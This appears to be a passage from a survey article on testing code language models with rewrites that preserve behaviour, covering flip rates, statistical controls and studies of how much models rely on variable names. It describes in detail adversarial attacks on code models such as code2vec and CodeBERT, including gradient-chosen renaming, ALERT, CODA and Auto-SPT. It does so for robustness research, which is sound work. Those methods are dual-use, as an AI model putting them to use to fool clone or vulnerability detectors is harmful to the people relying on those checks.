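If each answer is either right (loss 0) or wrong (loss 1), the average worst-case loss equals 1 minus the all-correct share, provided the worst case is taken over all versions, including the original. Worst-case loss is the more general measure, and it is useful when a model gives a graded score, such as the probability that two programs are equivalent.

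The all-correct share falls as k grows, even for a model that is equally good on every version. A model with an independent 0.95 chance of getting each version right would get all of ten versions right only 60% of the time, so a published figure means little without k. But real errors are rarely independent. Spiess and colleagues generated ten new inputs per function, and GPT-5.2 was right on 80% of them. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right on all ten inputs for about 10% of the functions, but it achieved this for 56%. Its mistakes were concentrated in certain functions, which an average over inputs would have hidden.

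### An example with 100 programs

Suppose a tester renames the variables in 100 programs and asks a model for the output of each version.

| Answer before | Answer after | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 10 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 4 |

Accuracy drops only 2 points, from 80% to 78%, but 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 answers changed, so the flip rate is 18%. Li and colleagues' definition excludes the last row, which makes the flip rate 14%. The model got both versions right for 72 programs, so the all-correct share is 72%.

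Because the same programs appear in both conditions, the 2-point drop should be checked with a paired test, usually McNemar's. This test counts only the programs that the model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. After renaming, the model went from right to wrong on 8 programs and from wrong to right on 6. If renaming had no tendency to hurt or help, a split at least this uneven would occur about 79% of the time, so the test gives no reason to believe that renaming lowered accuracy. If the split had been 20 to 6, the probability would have been about 1%.

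McNemar's test only checks for a change in accuracy. If a rewrite changed half of a model's answers, but as many became right as became wrong, the test would find no difference. To judge the 18 flips, the tester has to know how many answers would have changed without the rewrite.

### Controls

The most basic control is to run the unchanged program again. If a model gives answer a with probability p(a), the chance that two runs disagree is

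1 − Σ p(a)².

If a model answers correctly 90% of the time on every program and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, two runs on the same text disagree with probability 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. It would produce 18 flips per 100 programs on average with no rewrite at all. Testers can reduce this noise by having the model always pick its most probable next piece of text, as Li and colleagues did, or by collecting several answers. Lam and colleagues collected three answers per question when models answered directly, but only one when models reasoned step by step. Asgari and colleagues found that few studies report confidence intervals or test for statistical significance, which leaves many published flip rates without a noise estimate for comparison.

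Repeated runs do not detect sensitivity to how the program is written. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, which often don't match the units of a programming language. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model receives `.factorial` as `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot leaves the program's behaviour unchanged but splits the text into a dot and the whole word ` factorial`. This changed a model's translation of the program from wrong to right.

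One study tested nine models on fixing, summarising and translating code, using 24 rewrites that changed only spacing or the style of names, such as `closestPair` becoming `closest_pair`. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, flipped between right and wrong on 6.09% of altered inputs. Averaged across the models, no single rewrite moved accuracy by more than 2.9 percentage points. The rewrites also break conventions that programmers follow, so changes in how the code is split into tokens may not be the whole cause. Because style changes alone can flip about 6% of answers, a renaming test that finds a similar rate is not yet evidence about whether models understand what programs do.

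A tester can deal with this by matching the versions. The tester can compare misleading names with neutral names that split into the same number of tokens, and dead code with an equally long addition that mentions none of the program's variables. The number of steps should match too, for the reasons given in the discussion of flattening.

A fair test must also control for the prompt. With the standard *CRUXEval* prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the original functions and 76% after Spiess and colleagues renamed the variables. It also scored 76% when they left the functions unchanged but used a prompt that also mentioned types and errors, so the first drop alone doesn't show that the model relies heavily on names. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% under the new prompt, so the prompt had not made the task harder in general. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score seems to have depended on the exact combination of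 familiar prompt and familiar program, and renaming was one of several changes that could lower it. This may be because the benchmark was in its training data, a risk that leads careful testers to include programs written after the model's release.

### Typical cases and worst cases

Testing a model on randomly chosen rewrites estimates how it behaves on a typical variant, while searching for the most damaging rewrite estimates how badly it can behave. The two methods can give very different results for the same model. Suppose every program has 20 possible variants and a model is wrong on exactly one of them. A random variant reveals an error 5% of the time, but a thorough search finds the variant that the model gets wrong for every program. A paper could then accurately report that an attack "succeeded on 100% of programs", even though the model is right on 95% of variants.

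Whether typical or worst-case performance matters more depends on the use. A company whose programmers have varied habits cares mostly about the typical case. A security team has to consider the worst case, because an attacker can try variants until one works. "Random" also needs a definition. Spiess and colleagues drew their replacement names from 50 large Python projects, with common names more likely, so their results apply to ordinary names in the wrong place, not to strings of random letters.

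According to Asgari and colleagues, the most common technique is to apply a fixed or random set of rewrites once. Many other studies search for rewrites that make the model fail, for example with genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate the most damaging variants, or with the model's gradients. A search gives only a lower limit on how badly a model can do, because a better search might succeed where the first found nothing.

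Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, automated the whole process with a language model. Their target was clone detectors, models that score how likely two programs are to be equivalent. If M(x, x′) is that score, the search looks for

the x′ that maximises 1 − M(x, x′), provided that x′ passes the equivalence check.

The researchers first give the language model five programs and a list of existing rewrites, and it proposes a new rewrite that would apply to all five. It then writes several versions of a tool that performs the rewrite. The researchers run each version on 1,000 programs and keep the one that does best at both preserving behaviour, as judged by unit tests, and increasing the detector's distance. Finally, a search chains the rewrites together. In each round it applies every rewrite to the most promising candidates, drops the results that fail the tests,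 and keeps the best of the rest.

For a version of CodeBERT trained to detect clones, the average distance between a program and its rewritten version was 0.947, compared with 0.243 for rewrites from earlier work. Equivalent programs should have a distance of 0. The method produced 20 new rewrites, such as "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration". With the best rewrite, 840 of 1,000 programs were changed and still passed the tests, compared with 11 for the worst.

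A weak equivalence check is more dangerous when rewrites are chosen by search. The search rewards high distance, and a good detector gives a high distance to programs that behave differently. So if a few broken variants pass the unit tests, the search will tend to select them, and the evaluation will count the detector's correct answers as errors. A random sample would include such variants only as often as they occur.

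### When the rewrite changes the program

Rewrites meant to preserve behaviour sometimes change it. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) set out to reuse other researchers' rewrites and found 94 of them in 28 publications. Nineteen of the publications shared code, and four of those offered several rewrites that worked on C or C++. This gave 39 rewrites to try on a standard collection of functions labelled as vulnerable or safe. The researchers inspected up to 20 rewritten functions for each rewrite and found that 23 of the 39 had changed what at least one function did.

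One faulty rewrite moved the declaration of a variable into the loop that used it, roughly like this:

```c
/* before */
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) b[i] = 0;

/* after */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) b[i] = 0;
```

The second loop now refers to a variable that no longer exists there. A compiler would normally catch this error, but many datasets consist of isolated functions that nobody can compile or run.

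Hort and colleagues rejected a rewrite after a single bad case, so their figure of 23 out of 39 does not mean that most rewritten programs were faulty. Some of the failures came from using the tools on new data. One renaming tool, for instance, had not been designed for functions containing assembly code. The original studies may therefore have had fewer errors. But 20 clean cases are weak evidence that a rewrite preserves behaviour, since one that breaks 14% of programs would still pass 20 checks about one time in twenty.

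Faulty rewrites bias a test against the model. If 5% of the "equivalent" programs behave differently in a way that changes the right answer, a perfect model will have a flip rate of 5%. But faulty rewrites can't explain every changed prediction. With the 16 rewrites that passed inspection, two older vulnerability detectors still changed their predictions in 49% of cases.

The review by Asgari and colleagues also contains some doubtful cases. In one example, `b = -10` becomes `b = b - 10`, which is equivalent only if `b` was 0 beforehand. The original line was probably meant to be `b -= 10`. The review also counts added print statements as dead code, but they change what the program outputs, so adding them is safe only if the task concerns just the returned value.

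### Rewrites that no programmer would write

A rewrite can preserve behaviour and still produce code that nobody would write. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, give the example of a Java function for safe multiplication in which the parameter `val1` becomes `b5saeqw1`. After interviewing four senior developers, they defined a rewrite as unnatural if it makes the code harder to read or breaks the conventions of the original. Ten developers then judged about 1,100 rewritten versions of real Java bugs, rating 58.8% natural, 19.3% unnatural and the rest in between.

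The researchers also ran automatic bug-repair systems on these programs. Only 52.4% of the inputs that exposed a lack of robustness came from natural rewrites, and Le-Cong and colleagues conclude that unnatural rewrites can mislead researchers about how well repair systems work. But natural rewrites made up 58.8% of the total, so if the two percentages have comparable bases, the other rewrites caused failures only about 1.3 times as often. Natural rewrites alone still changed the predictions for 8.8% to 29.4% of bugs, depending on the system.

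Judging naturalness by hand took about 60 hours of developers' time in this study and cost around $800. The researchers tried to automate it by measuring how much less predictable the code becomes to a language model after the rewrite. This measure ranks a natural rewrite above an unnatural one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might be accurate enough to filter a large collection of rewrites, but not to judge individual ones.

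Whether unnatural code spoils a test depends on what the test is meant to show. A test of how often a repair tool will fail at work should use rewrites that programmers make in practice. To test whether a model relies on names, researchers can use strange ones, much as psychologists use invented words to study reading, provided that the strange names don't make the task harder in some other way. Unnatural rewrites also suit tests against attackers, who have no reason to keep their code natural when they want to hide what it does.

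## What did rewrites show about the first neural code models?

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers used rewrites to test small networks trained for a single task, then pretrained models such as CodeBERT, and then early language models that write code. Far larger language models have since replaced all these systems, but many of the test methods are still in use.

### Names chosen by gradient

In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) tried to make a trained model give a wrong answer they had chosen by renaming one variable. Their main target was code2vec, which predicts a Java method's name from its body, choosing among about 200,000 candidates.

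Their technique turns ordinary training around. Let θ be the network's weights, and let the loss J(θ, c, y) measure how far the network's output for code c is from the label y. Training keeps the code fixed and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ J(θ, c, y)

Here ∇_θ J is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Yefet and colleagues kept the weights fixed instead, and took the gradient with respect to a variable's name v:

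v′ = v − η ∇_v J(θ, c, y_bad)

where y_bad is the wrong label the attacker wants. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can move away from the correct one, y:

v′ = v + η ∇_v J(θ, c, y)

Taking a gradient requires writing the name as numbers. The researchers used a list with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary: 1 for the name in use and 0 for the rest. Suppose the vocabulary held only `array`, `ttypes` and `count`, so that `array` is (1, 0, 0). If the gradient for the label the attacker wants is (0.2, −1.5, 0.4) and η is 1, the step gives (0.8, 1.5, −0.4). The second entry is now the largest, so the new name is `ttypes`. Because the gradient is a local estimate, the attacker must run the model on the renamed code to check whether the label changed. If it didn't, the attacker takes another step. For code2vec, the search tried the two best names at each of two steps, or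 at most six names in total.

In one example, code2vec predicted the name `sort` for a sorting method with 98.54% confidence. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with 99.97% confidence. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the original method changed the prediction to `escape`.

Among methods that code2vec had named correctly, the renaming attack produced a wrong name 94% of the time. Forcing a particular wrong name was harder, with success rates ranging from 90% for `mergeFrom` to 17% for `clear`. Choosing random names from the vocabulary, with the same number of tries, still made 66% of the correct answers wrong, so much of the weakness could be found without access to the model's weights.

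Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which represent a program as a graph with extra links, such as those between uses of the same variable. The networks had to fill a blank in C# code with the right variable, and the attack renamed an unrelated variable. It succeeded on 42% of GGNN's correct answers and 16% of GNN-FiLM's, while random character changes succeeded on about 4% for each. The networks chose among at most five candidates, so the attack had far fewer wrong answers to push them towards than it did with code2vec, which may help explain why they look much sturdier.

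The researchers then tried to defend code2vec. The table shows how much each defence reduced performance on unaltered code and what share of correct answers stayed correct under the renaming attack. F1 combines the share of predicted words that were right with the share of right words that the model predicted. The undefended model's F1 starts at 100 because the test used only methods it had named correctly.

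| Defence | F1 with no attack | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6% |
| Hide all variable names, no retraining | 80 | 100% |
| Retrain without variable names | 90 | 100% |
| Hide the one name that fits least with the others | 98 | 74% |
| Train on original and attacked code together | 95 | 69% |
| Fine-tune on attacked code afterwards | 85 | 14% |
| Cut the vocabulary to 10,000 names | 93 | 7% |

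Hiding the name that fits in least appeared to protect the model well with little drawback, but the test used only an attacker who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could look for names that fit in better. Training on original and attacked code together was about three times slower.

The row for retraining without variable names is interesting for another reason. That model still scored 90, so most of these methods could be named without any variable names at all. The original model had apparently learned to lean on evidence it could often have done without. (The retrained model could still use other words in the code, such as the names of methods that it called, so its score is not a measure of semantic skill.)

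### Ordinary rewrites, with no search

An attacker looks for the worst case. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, instead applied six common rewrites to Java methods, one place at a time, without checking which would do damage. This gave them 2.8 million rewritten methods. They tested code2vec, its successor code2seq and a GGNN, all on predicting method names. These are the average flip rates:

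| Rewrite | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable to `var0`, `var1`, ... | 45% | 48% | 33% |
| Swap two independent statements | 65% | 43% | 29% |
| Add an unused string variable | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Exchange `for` and `while` | 52% | 44% | 33% |
| Turn `switch` into `if` | 38% | 33% | 45% |
| Reverse a true/false variable throughout | 49% | 49% | 33% |

No single rewrite was the most disruptive for all three models. Swapping statements was the most disruptive for code2vec, probably because code2vec learns a separate representation for each whole path through the syntax tree, and a swap can create paths that it has rarely or never seen. The newer code2seq builds each path's representation from the path's parts.

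These flip rates make the models look worse than they were, because most flips replaced one wrong name with another. When code2vec was trained on the largest collection, renaming changed 42% of its answers, but 37% of all its answers changed from one wrong name to another. Rewrites turned 23% of code2vec's correct answers wrong, compared with 20% of code2seq's and under 5% of the GGNN's. The GGNN may have kept more of its correct answers because its graph includes links for how data moves through a method.

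Swapping two independent statements made 37% of code2vec's correct answers wrong, even with the largest training set. These errors are hard to justify because the swap, unlike renaming, removes no real evidence about a method's name.

More training data seemed to help the two path-based models. As the collection grew from 11 Java projects to about 9,500, code2vec's flip rate fell from 55% to 42% for renaming and from 69% to 30% for replacing `switch`. The GGNN showed no steady trend. But each collection had its own test methods, and the smallest had just one test project, so easier test code may explain some of the improvement.

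Both studies tested code2vec on methods from the same large Java collection, so their ways of renaming can be roughly compared. By my calculation from Rabin and colleagues' breakdown, one fixed renaming made about 17% of correct answers wrong. A handful of random names did so for 66%, and a handful chosen by gradient for 94%. The copies of code2vec were trained separately, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

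### Pretrained models and natural-looking names

Researchers soon attacked pretrained models such as CodeBERT too. Early attacks often gave variables unnatural names. One replaced `buffer` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which a code reviewer would reject. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) built ALERT, an attack that chooses more natural names and would have replaced `buffer` with `queue`.

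ALERT hides a variable's name, has a pretrained model fill the gap, and keeps the 30 suggestions whose internal representations are closest to that of the original name. It ranks the variables by how much hiding each name lowers the target model's confidence in the right answer. It then renames them in that order, each time keeping the replacement that lowers confidence most. If this fails, a genetic algorithm tries combinations of replacements. The attacker needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. Four programmers rated how natural the new names looked, and ALERT's averaged nearly 4 out of 5, compared with about 2 for the older attack.

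To separate the effect of the names from the effect of the search, Yang and colleagues also ran the older attack with ALERT's names, which it picks among largely at random. The table shows the share of correct answers that each search turned into wrong ones. GraphCodeBERT is a version of CodeBERT trained with information about data flow.

| Task | CodeBERT, random search | CodeBERT, ALERT | GraphCodeBERT, random search | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT |
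|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this C function vulnerable? | 36% | 54% | 55% | 77% |
| Do these two Java methods do the same thing? | 20% | 28% | 3% | 8% |
| Who wrote this Python file? | 19% | 36% | 32% | 61% |

The attacks succeeded most often on the tasks that are the weakest tests of whether a model understands what code does. One is identifying a file's author, where names are legitimate evidence. Another is vulnerability detection, a yes-or-no task on which both models were right only 64% of the time before the attacks, so many of their correct answers were probably close calls. The task of comparing two methods depends most on behaviour. The models started at about 97% accuracy on it, and GraphCodeBERT kept 92% of its correct answers under the stronger attack.

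### Models that write code

A model that writes code can fail in many more ways than a classifier, which chooses from a fixed set of answers. Generated code can also be run, and in *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) used this to test models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with unit tests. They made over 30 kinds of change to the prompts, covering the written description, the function's name, the code and its layout. For changes to the code or its layout, the prompt included the first half of a correct solution, which the model had to finish.

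There was no search for damaging versions. The researchers generated five random versions for each kind of change, and a model got credit only if it solved every version of every change in a category. The strongest model they tested was CodeGen-16B, in the variant specialised for Python:

| Part of the prompt changed | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, all versions | MBPP, original | MBPP, all versions |
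|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Code | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Layout | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

The code category has six kinds of rewrite, with up to five versions of each, and the model must pass every version to be credited with solving a problem. The fall from 57.1% to 3.8% therefore doesn't mean that a typical rewrite made the model fail nearly every problem.

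Small rewrites sometimes caused odd failures. CodeGen-16B correctly wrote `remove_lowercase`, a function that strips lower-case letters from a string. When the function was renamed `removeLowercase`, the model's code returned the string in lower case instead. In another case, the researchers inserted a loop that runs zero times just before the point where the model had to continue. The model added only a blank line and left the function unfinished.

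Some of the failures may have occurred because the altered prompt described a slightly different problem. Changes to the description included typos and swapped synonyms, and when five programmers compared original and altered prompts, a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in only 90% of cases.

### Filling in a missing operator

The best evidence on the other side comes from Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*. They used CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT for the job these models had practised in pretraining, which is filling in a hidden piece of code. The hidden piece was a comparison operator, as in this Java fragment:

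```java
if (user == null) { user = new User(); }
else { user.refresh(); }
```

Swapping the two branches preserves the behaviour only if `==` becomes `!=`:

```java
if (user != null) { user.refresh(); }
else { user = new User(); }
```

A model that sees the second version with its operator hidden should now answer `!=`. This tests equivariance, and a model that gave the same answer for both versions would never get both right. The researchers also swapped operands, turning `a > b` into `b < a`. They took the code from the test portion of a de-duplicated public collection and checked the rewrites by hand.

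GraphCodeBERT filled in the operator correctly in 88% of the original programs and 68% of the versions with swapped branches, and it got both versions right 65% of the time. For swapped operands, the figures were 95%, 92% and 91%. A similar model trained on English text got both versions right only 2% of the time for branches and 10% for operands. Giving the variables uninformative names lowered GraphCodeBERT's 65% for branches only slightly.

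Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a robust representation of what code computes. The operand-swap result supports this less than it seems to, because about five-sixths of the cases in their counts by operator are `==` or `!=`, which stay the same when their operands are swapped. For the other four operators, where the correct answer changes, I calculate that accuracy fell from 84% to 59%.

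The branch swap always requires a new operator, and in that test accuracy on the same four operators fell from 58% to 23%. When `<` should have become `>=`, GraphCodeBERT got it right in only 20 of 95 cases. It often answered `>` instead, which reverses the direction but leaves out the case where the two values are equal. The same one-character difference changed the result of `count_above`.

GraphCodeBERT was not just recalling exact text from its training data. The researchers searched that data and found neither version of the condition for 55% of the branch-swap examples. The model still got both versions right in 53% of those cases, compared with 85% when both had appeared. But programmers often write null checks in both orders, with many different variable names. A model that had learned "create the object if it's missing" as a pattern could fill in either version of the example above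 without working out what the program does.

I think a wide range of learned patterns explains these results better than a general understanding of semantics, mainly because accuracy dropped so far on the less common operators. The patterns had to be fairly rich, though, linking a condition to what happens in each branch, because a model that only matched familiar names or strings could not have achieved these results.

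### How much depended on the search

All of these models changed some answers after a rewrite, but the same model could look fairly robust or very fragile depending on who tested it. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) describes an attack called CODA. It finds the model's second most likely label for a program, collects similar training programs with that label, and rewrites the target program to resemble them. In one case, CODA gave a sorting function the `while` loops and variable names of a function that checks for palindromes, and CodeBERT then labelled it a palindrome checker with 91% confidence.

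One task was to sort C programs into 104 classes by what they do, and CodeBERT was 98% accurate on it. ALERT broke 10% of its correct answers, an attack called CARROT broke 44%, and CODA broke 57%. When GraphCodeBERT judged whether two methods do the same thing, ALERT broke 8% of its correct answers and CODA broke 27%. Part of the gap arises because CODA changes loops and other structures, while ALERT only changes names. But better searches also found more failures with renaming alone. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, drew names from a much larger pool and had a higher success rate than ALERT on all 18 models they attacked.

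*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks and found that those with high success rates tended to take longer and produce less natural code. An attack success rate from this period therefore partly reflects how long the attacker searched and how unnatural a program they would accept.

The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. Du and colleagues list twelve attacks published between 2020 and 2022, most of them on models that name or summarise code, or that classify it by function, author or vulnerability. Judging whether two programs do the same thing and classifying programs by function come closest to depending on behaviour alone. None of the twelve tested whether a model could predict what a program returns.

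## How much do language models lean on names?

The attacks of 2019 to 2023 did not test whether models could predict a program's output. In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues tested this on much larger models, along with code summarisation. They describe a program as having two channels, its structure, which determines what it does, and its names, which convey what it is for. Renaming removes the information in the names but keeps the structure intact, so by their account it should make summaries worse without affecting output prediction.

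### Summaries without names

The researchers used two collections of Python code. ClassEval contains classes like the Minesweeper game, with descriptive names (the median variable name has about eight characters). LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems, and its median variable name has about two characters. Four models summarised the code with its original names and with obscured ones. GPT-4o then rated each summary from 1 to 5 against a reference summary, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100.

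| Model | ClassEval classes, original | ClassEval classes, renamed | Contest code, original | Contest code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

GPT-4o's score fell by nearly 29 points on whole classes, even though it graded its own output. On contest code, the four models' scores fell by only about three points on average.

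As the Minesweeper example showed, a summary can miss a program's purpose and still describe its behaviour correctly, so a model that understands the code well could still show the large drop. A reader also can't always work out the purpose from the structure. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on methods from 51 recent Java projects. Standard tools had replaced the names, and the models were asked for the originals. Even in the best setting, which also showed the methods that call the target or that it calls, the models recovered only 16% of names exactly. Exact matching is strict (`logger` didn't count as correct where the original was `log`), and better models might do better. Still, many names in real projects probably contain information that the structure does not.

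Contest code is different because its purpose is usually clear from the algorithm. One example compares each character of a string with the one at the mirrored position and writes the smaller of the two in both places. The result is a palindrome whatever the variables are called, and the models' summaries still described it as one after the names were changed.

### Output prediction should not have changed

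In a preliminary experiment, accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. Le and colleagues don't say which model produced these figures. These drops are harder to justify because the code fully determines the answer. The prompts also told the model to work through the program step by step, so it could trace the execution.

The main experiment separated the four renaming schemes and covered only programs with many branches, which left 37 ClassEval classes and 96 contest solutions. Each model answered five times per program. These are the averages across the four models:

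| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike strings | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | 81.1% | 87.2% |

The small differences on ClassEval mean little because it has only 37 classes, each worth 2.7 points. GPT-4o's drop from 76.6% to 70.2% with placeholders amounts to two or three classes, and Llama 4 Maverick gained two points. Running each program five times reduces the noise in a model's answers but doesn't make the 37 classes more representative. The evidence that look-alike strings do harm is stronger, since they had the lowest average on both collections. With them, DeepSeek V3 fell from 90.0% to 69.3% on ClassEval, and Llama fell from 80.2% to 56.4% on LiveCodeBench.

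Le and colleagues report "consistent reductions" on execution tasks in their abstract, but call the same kind of score "largely invariant" in their conclusion. The results in their table fit the abstract's description better.

### Recall, recognition and keeping track

Le and colleagues suggest that names matter, even though they have no effect on a program's output, because familiar names trigger recall of memorised solutions. To test this, they gave the programs new inputs that produce different outputs from those in the original datasets, and counted how often a model still answered with the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama's counts were 9, 5 and 3. These answers are hard to explain without some form of memorisation, and renaming clearly disrupted it.

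But this kind of recall doesn't explain most of the lost accuracy. If recalled outputs had been raising the scores, the schemes that suppressed recall most should have lowered accuracy most. Misleading names nearly eliminated GPT-4o's old answers, yet its accuracy on the original inputs fell only from 82.9% to 82.3%. Look-alike strings eliminated fewer of the old answers but lowered its accuracy by 14 points. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on LiveCodeBench, but it still lost more than seven points there with look-alike strings.

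Alternatively, names may help a reader keep track of values, a third use that the two-channel account leaves out. To trace a program, a model has to find the latest value of each variable, and it can confuse two long strings of near-identical characters much more easily than `total` and `limit`. A model that made more mistakes because it confused variable names could still understand what each operation does.

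Names can also help a model recognise an algorithm without recalling any particular answer. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, give an example with a Java function called `binomialCoefficient`, which counts the ways to choose k items from n. Its main part, in Python, would be:

```python
if k > n - k:
    k = n - k
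res = 1
for i in range(k):
    res = res * (n - i) // (i + 1)
```

A language model was asked for the output with n = 3 and k = 2. It recognised the function by its name and used the formula to answer 3. The researchers then renamed everything, added dead code and changed the control flow. This time the model traced the program: k becomes 1, the loop runs once, and `res` goes from 1 to 3. Both answers were right. Using the formula is a sensible shortcut when the code implements it, but it would also give 3 if the loop had a bug.

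I think the difficulty of keeping track of names best explains the results for the look-alike strings. It explains the placeholders less well, since `var1` and `var2` are easy to tell apart, and lost recognition may matter more there. Neither explanation predicts that medical terms would lower LiveCodeBench scores by nine points and misleading names by only three. With 96 programs, that gap could be partly luck.

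Le and colleagues released the renamed classes as a benchmark called ClassEval-Obf, which they recommend as a more reliable test of reasoning about execution. The renaming makes it harder for models to use names for recall. But when the new names are look-alike strings, a low score can reflect poor legibility as well as weak reasoning, so the version with placeholder names is a fairer test of whether a model needs informative names.

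### False names can pull an answer towards them

A drop in accuracy after renaming doesn't show whether the cause was the loss of the old names or the misleading effect of the new ones. To separate these causes, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced a function's names with names from another, randomly chosen function. They then gave the model a description of each function and asked which one matched the renamed code.

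| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost perfectly when placeholders replaced the names, so the code contained enough evidence to choose the right description. With misleading names, the same models chose the wrong description about a quarter of the time. This is stronger evidence of over-reliance on names than a vague summary of a class with no names. However, all four models are old, and choosing between two descriptions doesn't require tracing a program exactly.

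Shen and colleagues also tested code completion, where the evidence is weaker. In one case, a function meant to compute the mean absolute deviation of a list was given the name `even_odd_count`, and GPT-3.5-turbo continued it by counting even and odd numbers. The prompt contained no description of the task, only the signature and the first lines of the body. Those lines computed an average, which was a reason to doubt the name. But the name was the only direct statement of what the programmer wanted, so following it was not obviously a mistake.

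### Inferring types with every name stripped

Type inference offers a cleaner test, because the answer follows from the code by fixed rules. A type signature states what kinds of value a function takes and returns. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TF-Bench, a benchmark built from 188 functions in Haskell's standard library. System F is the formal type system on which Haskell's core language is based. Each task gives the model a function's code and the signatures of everything it calls, and the model must supply the function's own signature.

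One task concerns `break`, which splits a list at the first element that passes a test. In simplified form:

```haskell
not  :: Bool -> Bool
span :: (a -> Bool) -> [a] -> ([a], [a])
(.)  :: (b -> c) -> (a -> b) -> a -> c

break p = span (not . p)
```

The expression `not . p` means "apply `p`, then `not`". Since `not` accepts only a `Bool` (true or false), `p` must return one. `span` takes a test on list elements, then a list, and returns two lists. So the type is `break :: (a -> Bool) -> [a] -> ([a], [a])`.

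The stripped version of the benchmark replaces every name, including those of built-in types such as `Bool`:

```haskell
f1 :: T1 -> T1
f2 :: (t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> ([t1], [t1])
f3 :: (t2 -> t3) -> (t1 -> t2) -> t1 -> t3

f4 f5 = f2 (f1 `f3` f5)
```

The same steps now give `f4 :: (t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> ([t1], [t1])`. The correct answer changes along with the names, so this tests equivariance. A compiler checks whether the model's signature is equivalent to the correct one, so choosing different letters for the generic types doesn't count as an error.

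He and colleagues define a robustness score as

robustness score = accuracy on the stripped tasks / accuracy on the ordinary tasks.

A model that did not use names would score 100%. o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the two highest scores in their main comparison. They later added results for newer models, and the last two scores below are calculated from the accuracies in those results.

| Model | Ordinary | Stripped | Robustness score |
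|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.9% | 52.7% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.4% | 55.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% | 53.0% | 59.1% |

Ranking models by this ratio can be misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more tasks than o3 in both versions, but o3 has the higher ratio because it did worse on the ordinary tasks.

Even the best of these models failed at least 44% of the stripped tasks, although every task contained the information needed to solve it, which is a serious weakness in formal reasoning. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the functions come from some of the most familiar Haskell code. A model could have memorized the signature of `break` and answer without using its definition, which would inflate its score on the original tasks. The rewrite also goes well beyond ordinary renaming. When He and colleagues applied its parts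 separately to three earlier models, hiding type names such as `Int` and `Bool` hurt performance most, followed by hiding the names of functions and variables. Programmers don't choose the names of built-in types, and models rarely have to read code without them.

Shen and colleagues found that renaming had almost no effect in a much milder test of type inference. They chose 317 Python variables whose types follow from nearby code, such as a variable that starts as an empty list, and renamed only one variable each time. Accuracy for three older models changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points from the original, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Apparently a model can infer a variable's type without its original name when other clues remain nearby. TF-Bench removes nearly all the verbal clues, so models must deduce the type without them.

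### Newer measurements

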